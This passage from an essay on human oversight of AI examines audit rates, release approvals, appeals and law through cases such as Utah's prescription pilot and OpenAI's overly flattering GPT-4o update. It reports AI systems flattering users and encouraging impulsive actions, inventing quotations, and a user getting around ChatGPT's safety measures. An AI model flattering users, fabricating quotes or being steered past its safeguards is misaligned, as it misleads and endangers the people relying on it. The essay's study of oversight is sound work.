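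Independent review came late. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary published in March, found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also mentions outside validation of Doctronic's data. According to the slides, the physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the physicians and the system could miss the same problems, and the physicians knew what the system had recommended.

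Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

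### What should allow physicians to stop checking each renewal

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of phase one, provided the physicians can catch the errors, but it can't justify phase two, in which the medicine reaches the patient before a physician has looked at the case.

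The state would first have to say how much harm it will accept. The original agreement lists how often physicians and the AI agree as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. If officials would tolerate one seriously harmful renewal in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 representative cases without one, by the rule of three. They might accept fewer cases for an antihistamine and demand more for a blood thinner. The state has already treated some drugs differently. It removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days.

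Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems treat conditions such as mild acne, have firmer requirements. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, a system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should automatically block a prescription. This is better than an unspecified benchmark, but the total number of cases can overstate how thoroughly the hard stops were tested. If only 20 of 400 patients have a hard stop, the other 380 don't test whether the system catches them. A system that catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of about 14%.

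The people judging the renewals should also have more information than the system had. An independent panel could take a random set of completed cases, obtain the patients' full records and decide each case without seeing the AI's recommendation. Planted test cases would help cover rare dangers, such as a patient who has just begun taking a drug that interacts badly with the one being renewed. The state would then need to follow patients long enough to see whether they were admitted to hospital.

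Defenders of the pilot could object that this holds AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. The state's memorandum makes a good case for this objection. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little attention to each one, and pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. Delay also does harm, because people who run out of medicine may stop taking it. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

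A fair test would compare the system with ordinary renewals rather than with perfection. The state could randomly assign suitable requests to the AI or to the usual process, have the independent panel judge both sets, and count missed doses as well as harmful renewals. If the AI did no worse, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference that mattered, requiring a physician's approval for each renewal would be hard to defend.

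The result would apply only to the version in the trial. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications, since physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. If a new version approved all of those cases, about 11% of its renewals would be of a kind the old version referred to a physician. The company should have to show that the new version is safe in those cases before letting it approve them unchecked.

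Sampling in phase three would not reliably catch a problem of this sort. If ten of the 1,000 renewals the system issued in a month were harmful, a 10% sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and a 5% sample about 40% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the harm. Phase three therefore suits a system whose risks the state already understands. The state should return to full review after a serious incident, as it requires in the newer pilots.

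### Launching with a failed test

Utah's officials are still trying to get information they lack, whereas *The Washington Post* had such information before it launched an AI-generated podcast in its app in December 2025. The podcast turned the newspaper's articles into a separate audio briefing for each listener. No editor could hear every version first, so the decision to launch was the best opportunity to prevent errors.

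The news site Semafor reported that the company had run three rounds of tests, in which between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed to meet its publication standards. Even a small test can detect a failure rate that high. The internal reviewers also doubted that more small changes to the AI's instructions would help much. The product team nevertheless recommended launching the product and working on the remaining problems afterwards.

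Within two days, staff had found mispronounced words, invented or misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. The company defended the podcast as a beta, an early version it was still improving.

A small beta can be a responsible way to learn what testing can't reveal, if participants understand the risk. That defence is weak here because the tests had already revealed the problem. Calling the software a beta also doesn't help listeners tell which quotation is false. It doesn't protect people when the software makes up quotes from them, and they never agreed to take part in an experiment.

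OpenAI's release of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a less clear case. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

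The new version did well in formal tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, which flattery could explain. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified flattery, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured it. Managers chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' vague warning, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

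The people who approved this launch lacked a crucial measurement, but they had a reason to look further and could have delayed it while the testers worked out what was bothering them. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it can't measure them perfectly, and will give more weight to hands-on testing.

Better tests would have helped OpenAI, and they may help Utah. They would have done little for *The Washington Post*, whose tests found the problems before launch. A company in that position needs a pass mark set before it sees the results, and somebody outside the product team who can stop the launch. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor internal tests suggests that a company can act on bad results even after planning a release. But an outsider can't tell from the number of test reports which companies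 will do so.

### Whether premarket review prevents harm

These cases are easy to learn about because something went wrong. A fairer test of release approval would measure how much harm it prevents. Medical devices are well suited to such a test because a regulator reviews many of them and records later recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. A recall does not always remove a device from the market, since the manufacturer may only have to correct the software or warn users.

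The early recalls show that authorised devices can have serious faults that emerge soon after they go into use. They don't show that review failed overall, because the recall figures leave out devices that the FDA turned down or that makers fixed in response to its questions. The other 94% of devices may also have unreported faults. A low recall rate can mean that a product is safe or that hospitals aren't checking it.

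Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation (tests of performance on patients or their data). This suggests that the evidence behind an approval matters, though devices with and without validation may differ in other ways. Such evidence is often limited. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 devices. About a quarter of the summaries stated that the manufacturer had done no clinical performance study, and only 12 devices had a randomised study. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which often requires no new trial on patients.

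Neither study compares AI devices that went through premarket review with similar ones that did not, so neither can measure the harm that review prevented. The closest comparison is older and concerns other kinds of device. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes for Medical Devices Approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang and colleagues, 2016) covers new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. At the time, Europe generally required less evidence of effectiveness than the United States. Safety alerts or recalls followed for 27% of the devices approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for other differences, the risk was about three times as high for the devices approved first in Europe.

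That is reasonable evidence that stricter review keeps some dangerous products off the market or gets them fixed. But manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, and the adjustment can't fully account for that. An implant stays much the same after approval, whereas an AI system can change with an update or behave differently in a hospital with another scanner. The comparison therefore supports demanding good evidence before release, but it doesn't show how long that evidence will remain valid for software.

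The FDA could help fill the gap by publishing anonymised figures on the AI devices it refused, the faults its questions exposed and the changes manufacturers made before authorisation. Researchers could then compare those faults with the ones behind later recalls to see which kinds of error premarket review catches and which it misses.

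## Does review after the event come soon enough?

Some faults get past release testing, and an organisation that reviews outputs afterwards finds them only once they have affected people. How many people depends on how much it reviews and how quickly it acts. Suppose auditors check a random share s of outputs and recognise a share d of the faults in them. Their chance of catching any particular faulty output is s × d. On average, the number of faulty outputs up to and including the first one they catch is

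1/(s × d)

If reviewers audit 10% of outputs and recognise half the faults they see, they will catch an average of one faulty output in 20 (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The benefits office's system drafts about four wrong refusals per working day, so the office would catch its first after about a week.

| Share audited (s) | Share of faults recognised (d) | Wrong refusals up to the first one caught | Working days |
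| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 11 | 3 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| 4% | 80% | 31 | 8 |
| 1% | 20% | 500 | 125 |

A full-time reviewer who spends 45 minutes on each case can audit about 4% of the refusals.

These are averages, and the office could be unlucky. If it audits 10% of cases and recognises half the faults in them, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 wrong refusals all go unnoticed. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% only after 59 wrong refusals. The auditors may also dismiss the first one they catch as a one-off. If they recognise the pattern only when they catch a third, the average number of wrong refusals by then rises to 60.

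The fault then continues until somebody stops it. If the office needs 60 working days to investigate and get the provider to repair the software, another 240 applicants are wrongly refused. Auditing twice as many letters would spare about ten people, while halving the 60 days would spare 120.

Whether 20 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. Twenty wrong meeting summaries are a nuisance, but anyone who doubts one can check the recording. If an AI system instead renews a drug for 20 patients who should no longer take it, and each renewal has a 5% chance of killing the patient, one death is expected by the time auditors catch the first error. In the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals. If they recognised half of the harmful renewals they reviewed, the first one they caught would be, on average, between the 20th and the 40th harmful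 renewal.

### What a high reversal rate means

An appeal depends on the affected person, who must suspect that the decision is wrong, learn how to challenge it and manage without the benefit while she waits. American health insurance has unusually good figures on how often people appeal.

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. Many require approval before a patient can move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. The US health department's watchdog examined such decisions by 19 insurers in June 2024. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their healthcare providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

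At those rates, every 1,000 refusals lead to 180 appeals and 171 reversals. The other 820 refusals stood because nobody appealed. If everyone had appealed, insurers would have reversed between 17% of refusals, if all 820 were correct, and 99%, if all 820 were wrong. We can't tell from the 95% reversal rate alone where in that range the true figure lies, because the people who appeal may have unusually strong cases.

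Insurers may also reverse a decision that was reasonable when they made it. Their trade association says reversals often follow when a doctor's office sends documents missing from the original request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement can lower the plan's public quality rating, so the insurer may lose less by reversing the decision itself.

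But people who don't appeal may have good cases too. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted by Connole, points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. She wants insurers to explain each reversal, which would show whether the original refusal came from missing paperwork or bad judgement. An independent audit of a few hundred refusals that nobody appealed would show roughly how often such refusals are wrong.

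Patients lose time, and often money, even when they win an appeal. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for nursing facility stays and other care in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

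### The nH Predict lawsuit

Half of the nursing-facility requests in the watchdog's review went through naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. NaviHealth developed nH Predict, the software at issue in a lawsuit by patients and their families. The watchdog's summary of its findings doesn't mention nH Predict, so these figures can't show that the software caused the refusals.

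The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict, which they say compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need care. They say it has a 90% error rate because, they allege, more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. This assumes that the refusals people appealed are typical of all refusals. They also say that only about 0.2% of people appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

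Individual patients' cases illustrate the delay. Glennette Kell was recovering from emergency leg surgery when, according to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care on 16 September 2023. An outside review organisation restored her coverage on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second refusal the day before. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. The complaint also says that Gene Lokken, another patient, died while his appeals were pending. The outside reviewers sometimes sided with UnitedHealth, rejecting several appeals by two other plaintiffs.

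In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation about reversal rates and denies telling staff to issue a new refusal after each successful appeal. It agrees that outside reviewers can restore benefits in individual cases. That can protect a patient like Kell for a time, but it does not by itself change how UnitedHealth uses the software.

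The court has not decided whether the main allegations are true. It dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a claim UnitedHealth calls a "faulty premise". The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but other changes could have contributed.

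The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it. A lawsuit can therefore expose a process that individual appeals do not. But the patients sued in November 2023, and nearly three years later the two sides still disagreed about what the software does.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents appealed, but for years they lost because the courts accepted the officials' harsh rule. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. Under that rule, it could demand the whole year's benefit back over a small problem, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

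From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Staff reviewed the high-scoring applications, so there was a human in the loop, but they received no explanation of the scores and couldn't tell what had made an applicant look suspicious.

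The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters, and in 2014 they stopped payments to hundreds who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had treated those parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority and also recommended compensation.

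The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents eventually qualified for compensation. Some had by then lost jobs, homes or relationships that repayment could not restore.

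Palmen had identified the injustice by early 2017 but had no power to stop it, so better sampling would not have fixed the problem. The appeals also failed as a check on the process, because a court that correctly applies a bad rule will keep confirming bad decisions.

### Dangerous conversations with chatbots

A chatbot company can use software to scan every conversation, which removes the sampling problem. But a flag protects people only if it triggers an effective response, and the volume makes human review difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If reviewers spent five minutes a week on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,900 full-time reviewers for this category alone.

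Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself that April. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. That trend should have been a strong reason for a person to look, even though a single message might have been ambiguous. The Raines allege that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted Adam's parents. Their account of the flags doesn't identify any employee who read the messages at the time.

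OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safety measures and that the excerpts in the complaint lacked context. The parties dispute whether the chatbot's responses were adequate and whether they caused his death.

OpenAI described its review system in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. If users appeared to be planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversations and could ban accounts or refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The next month it introduced parental controls. Trained staff review signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account and can alert the parents. This gives someone outside the conversation a chance to act, but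 only in families that have set up the controls.

In the other case, people did look at the account, which belonged to a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned it in June 2025 and said it had identified the account through "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

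On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI said the activity it saw in 2025 had not met its threshold for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reports. The ban had not kept the user off ChatGPT. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the company would now refer the banned account to the police.

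This review came eight months before the shooting, so speed was not the problem. The staff had to decide what a disturbing conversation meant. If only one in 10,000 flagged users went on to attack anyone, reporting them all would give police the names of 9,999 harmless people for each attacker, such as novelists and teenagers showing off. A referral might not have prevented the attack. But a ban does little to stop violence outside the chatbot, so OpenAI's decision left the public relying on someone else to notice the danger.

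Outsiders can't yet judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Other plaintiffs allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. People had already filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

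### Waymo's cars on freeways

Correction afterwards works better when the fault is obvious and somebody can restrict the system at once. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

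The cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that comparison is fair, taking every car off the road could have led to more injuries, which helps to explain why a narrow restriction made sense. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car handles a closed freeway, so the state had good reason to act on a handful of incidents.

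California also didn't have to wait for a repair, because a restriction can protect people while engineers work on the software. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one still had no fix. The freeway closure was partly a matter of luck, though, because the cars made their mistake in front of the police and hit nobody. If the fault had first appeared in a fatal crash, the same quick response would have protected only later road users.

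OpenAI's withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update also helped. Users could easily see and share the model's behaviour, and the company had an earlier version to return to. It began the withdrawal after three days, which limited the number of people affected but couldn't undo any impulsive decision the chatbot had already encouraged.

### Eight tutors and 2,493 chats

Most reviewers examine more routine records. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed chats between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five chats a week. They skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

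The tutors found the work repetitive and called it "boring" and "like a chore". They worried most that they couldn't tell whether it made any difference. Because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments first, the researchers used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine. Its new instructions were to keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints. By then, a student who had received too generous a hint in week two had long since finished that exercise.

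The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. The formula's d has no definite value until somebody decides what counts as a fault. The researchers argue that a better interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that the teaching team or another responsible body has to choose the standard.

In week nine the researchers also gave the tutors a redesigned interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which chats to read, and a page where they could discuss chats with one another. The filter made the work more interesting, but hand-picked chats can't show how often the assistant goes wrong, so an organisation would still need some random checks. Tutors could also message a student directly about a mistake, which could help that student without waiting for a change to the assistant. They still doubted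 whether their comments affected the assistant.

The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, so it doesn't show how many errors they caught. It was also a small test of the redesign, with eight participants and only about three weeks on the new interface. But it identifies a practical weakness in later review, since reviewers who never see any harm prevented have little reason to keep reading closely.

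### Setting a limit on failures

An organisation can decide in advance how many failures it will accept before a correction. If r is the number of faulty outputs per day, T the number of days between catching the first and stopping the rest, and N the most it will tolerate, later review is quick enough on average when

1/(s × d) + r × T ≤ N

Suppose the benefits office would accept 50 wrong refusals. A 10% audit that recognises half the faults will, on average, have let 20 happen by the time it catches the first. At four a day, the office then has seven and a half working days before it reaches 50. It will exceed that limit if it has to wait 60 days for the provider, but it could stay within it if the auditor had the authority to send every application with irregular pay to a caseworker the same afternoon.

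Auditors must also be able to see the fault. If they see only the system's income summary, they may recognise just 5% of the back-wages errors. On average, they would then catch the first error only after 200 wrong refusals, and so miss the limit before anyone had a chance to act.

The office would also have to be able to pay the 50 applicants the money owed and cover any late fees before a landlord evicts them. Where it can't, N may have to be zero. Review after the event can't meet that limit, because the left side of the formula is never less than one. Even if auditors check every output and recognise every fault, the first failure has already happened. The office would have to hold those decisions until a capable person had checked them, or not use the system for those decisions at all.

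## What laws, courts and contracts accept as human oversight

In November 2025 an arbitrator decided whether the American news publisher Politico had broken a promise of human oversight. The promise was in Politico's first contract with the PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Under the contract, the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) by NewsGuild, the parent union. AI used in newsgathering must also comply with Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight", as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*. The quoted clause doesn't specify who must provide the oversight or whether it must happen before publication.

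The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries put AI-written accounts of political events on Politico's home page during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico Pro, the publication's premium service, generate 500-word policy reports from its archive, with headlines and citations to journalists' work.

The union said nobody edited the live summaries before they appeared. MediaPost reports instead that editors controlled the tool but could barely keep up with its updates. Either way, errors reached the home page. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union also alleged that Politico removed the errors quietly instead of following its usual correction procedure.

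Management's best-documented defence applied only to Report-Builder. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, summarises the testimony of Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief. Schatz said the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output, so the newsroom's standards didn't apply to it. He did not argue that the engineers had provided the human oversight. When asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, he said no, because they did not reflect reality.

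The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November, finding that Politico had launched both products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight that the contract required. He described some Report-Builder material as "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. Politico's leaders told staff they respected the decision (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, the union announced in NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

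The ruling interprets one contract and doesn't bind other publishers. It also leaves open whether editors could satisfy the clause by testing a tool thoroughly and approving it for a defined use, without reading each output. But the contract gave journalists the right to take the company to an arbitrator, which many people affected by AI lack, including readers misled by a live summary.

Rules on human oversight can test presence, capacity or results. A presence test requires only that a person took part. A capacity test also requires that the person had the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome. A results test depends on what happened, such as how many errors reached the public or how many the reviewer caught. Politico's contract required human oversight and also set standards for the work itself, so both the errors and the absence of editors mattered.

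### When a signed decision is still "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to ask for human intervention, give a point of view and contest the decision.

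Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a person's signature is not enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated, although it would be if the word were read literally. The authorities call for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, in a case drivers had brought against Uber. The company had deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found too little evidence that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. An organisation that relies on its reviewers may therefore have to prove what they contributed, which the benefits office could not do with 50,000 signatures alone.

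The EU's Court of Justice considered a different problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. The agency gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

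The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

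If the benefits office bought a rating of "eligible" or "ineligible" from an outside firm and followed it nearly every time, the rating could count as the automated decision even though an officer signed the letter. The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". The court was concerned that the people affected might be unable to get an explanation from whoever had actually determined the outcome. That problem remains even when the rating is accurate.

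The largest penalty for automated decisions came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to tell people how their data is used. The fine was the second-largest under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*.

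Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) explains that the investigation behind the fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the authority that imposed the fine, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed.

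Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human had reviewed the decisions to block drivers. The fine therefore shows that a regulator will punish an organisation that leaves people out of such decisions, but it is weaker evidence of how a regulator would treat a company whose reviewer is badly overworked. The fine also came four years after the end of the period under investigation, too late to be much help to a driver who lost his income in 2019.

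Recruitment may be a better test. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. A recruiter who can reject a candidate with one click, but rarely has reason to disagree with the ranking, resembles the signing officer much more than Uber's software did.

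### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, don't depend on whether a decision is solely automated. The Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits also count as high-risk, so if the city were in the EU, the Act would cover the housing system whether or not an officer signed each letter.

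The Act imposes duties at three points:

| Point | Main duties | Closest arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before sale | The provider manages risks, tests the system, documents it and completes a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements | Release approval |
| During use | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer assigns capable people to do so | Live monitoring or case-by-case review |
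| After sale | The provider collects data on performance, reports serious incidents and corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules | After-the-fact review |

These duties are cumulative, so European lawmakers require product approval, oversight during use and review afterwards. A provider with excellent test results must still monitor its product, and a deployer can't skip oversight just because the provider has promised to monitor.

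For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment required before sale. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and most AI medical devices that fall under the high-risk rules. In the other cases, the provider judges its own product, much as OpenAI does, rather than waiting for an outside decision as a manufacturer does with the FDA. Public authorities can still demand the provider's documents and act against a dangerous product.

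Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

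This mainly tests whether people are able to oversee the system, and it doesn't normally require anyone to approve each output. The duty supervisor with a queue of letters could meet it if he had enough time and information to intervene. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for some police, border, migration and asylum uses.

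Critics doubt that people can do what the article requires. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, argues that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities", because overseers must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. The experiments on doctors partly support this criticism. An overseer can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice, as the doctors with 20 hours of AI training did.

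The Act refers to effective oversight, which gives a regulator some basis for looking at results. If the benefits office found that its signing officer stopped only 40% of the faulty letters, the regulator could argue that the oversight was ineffective. But the Act sets no minimum rate, and the office could reply that she had been trained, had full access to the payslips, could reject any letter and wasn't the only safeguard.

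Nobody has yet tested these arguments in a case about a high-risk system. According to McClune (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, the duties were due to apply from August 2026, but most global companies now have until December 2027. McClune complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply, how enforcement will work or who the person in the loop should be. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the Act provides for national authorities and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But the Act does leave the choice of person to organisations, and a company may give the job to someone who already has too much to do.

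Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires human involvement much later in the process. An online platform may use software to remove a post, but if a user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. This suits platforms with too many posts for people to review in advance. Schwemer and Koivisto question whether such late review can repair the harm of a wrongful removal. If a shopkeeper's sale announcement is removed on Friday, restoring it on Tuesday does little to help. Schwemer and Koivisto propose that the EU develop consistent definitions of human oversight, intervention and review across its laws.

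### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

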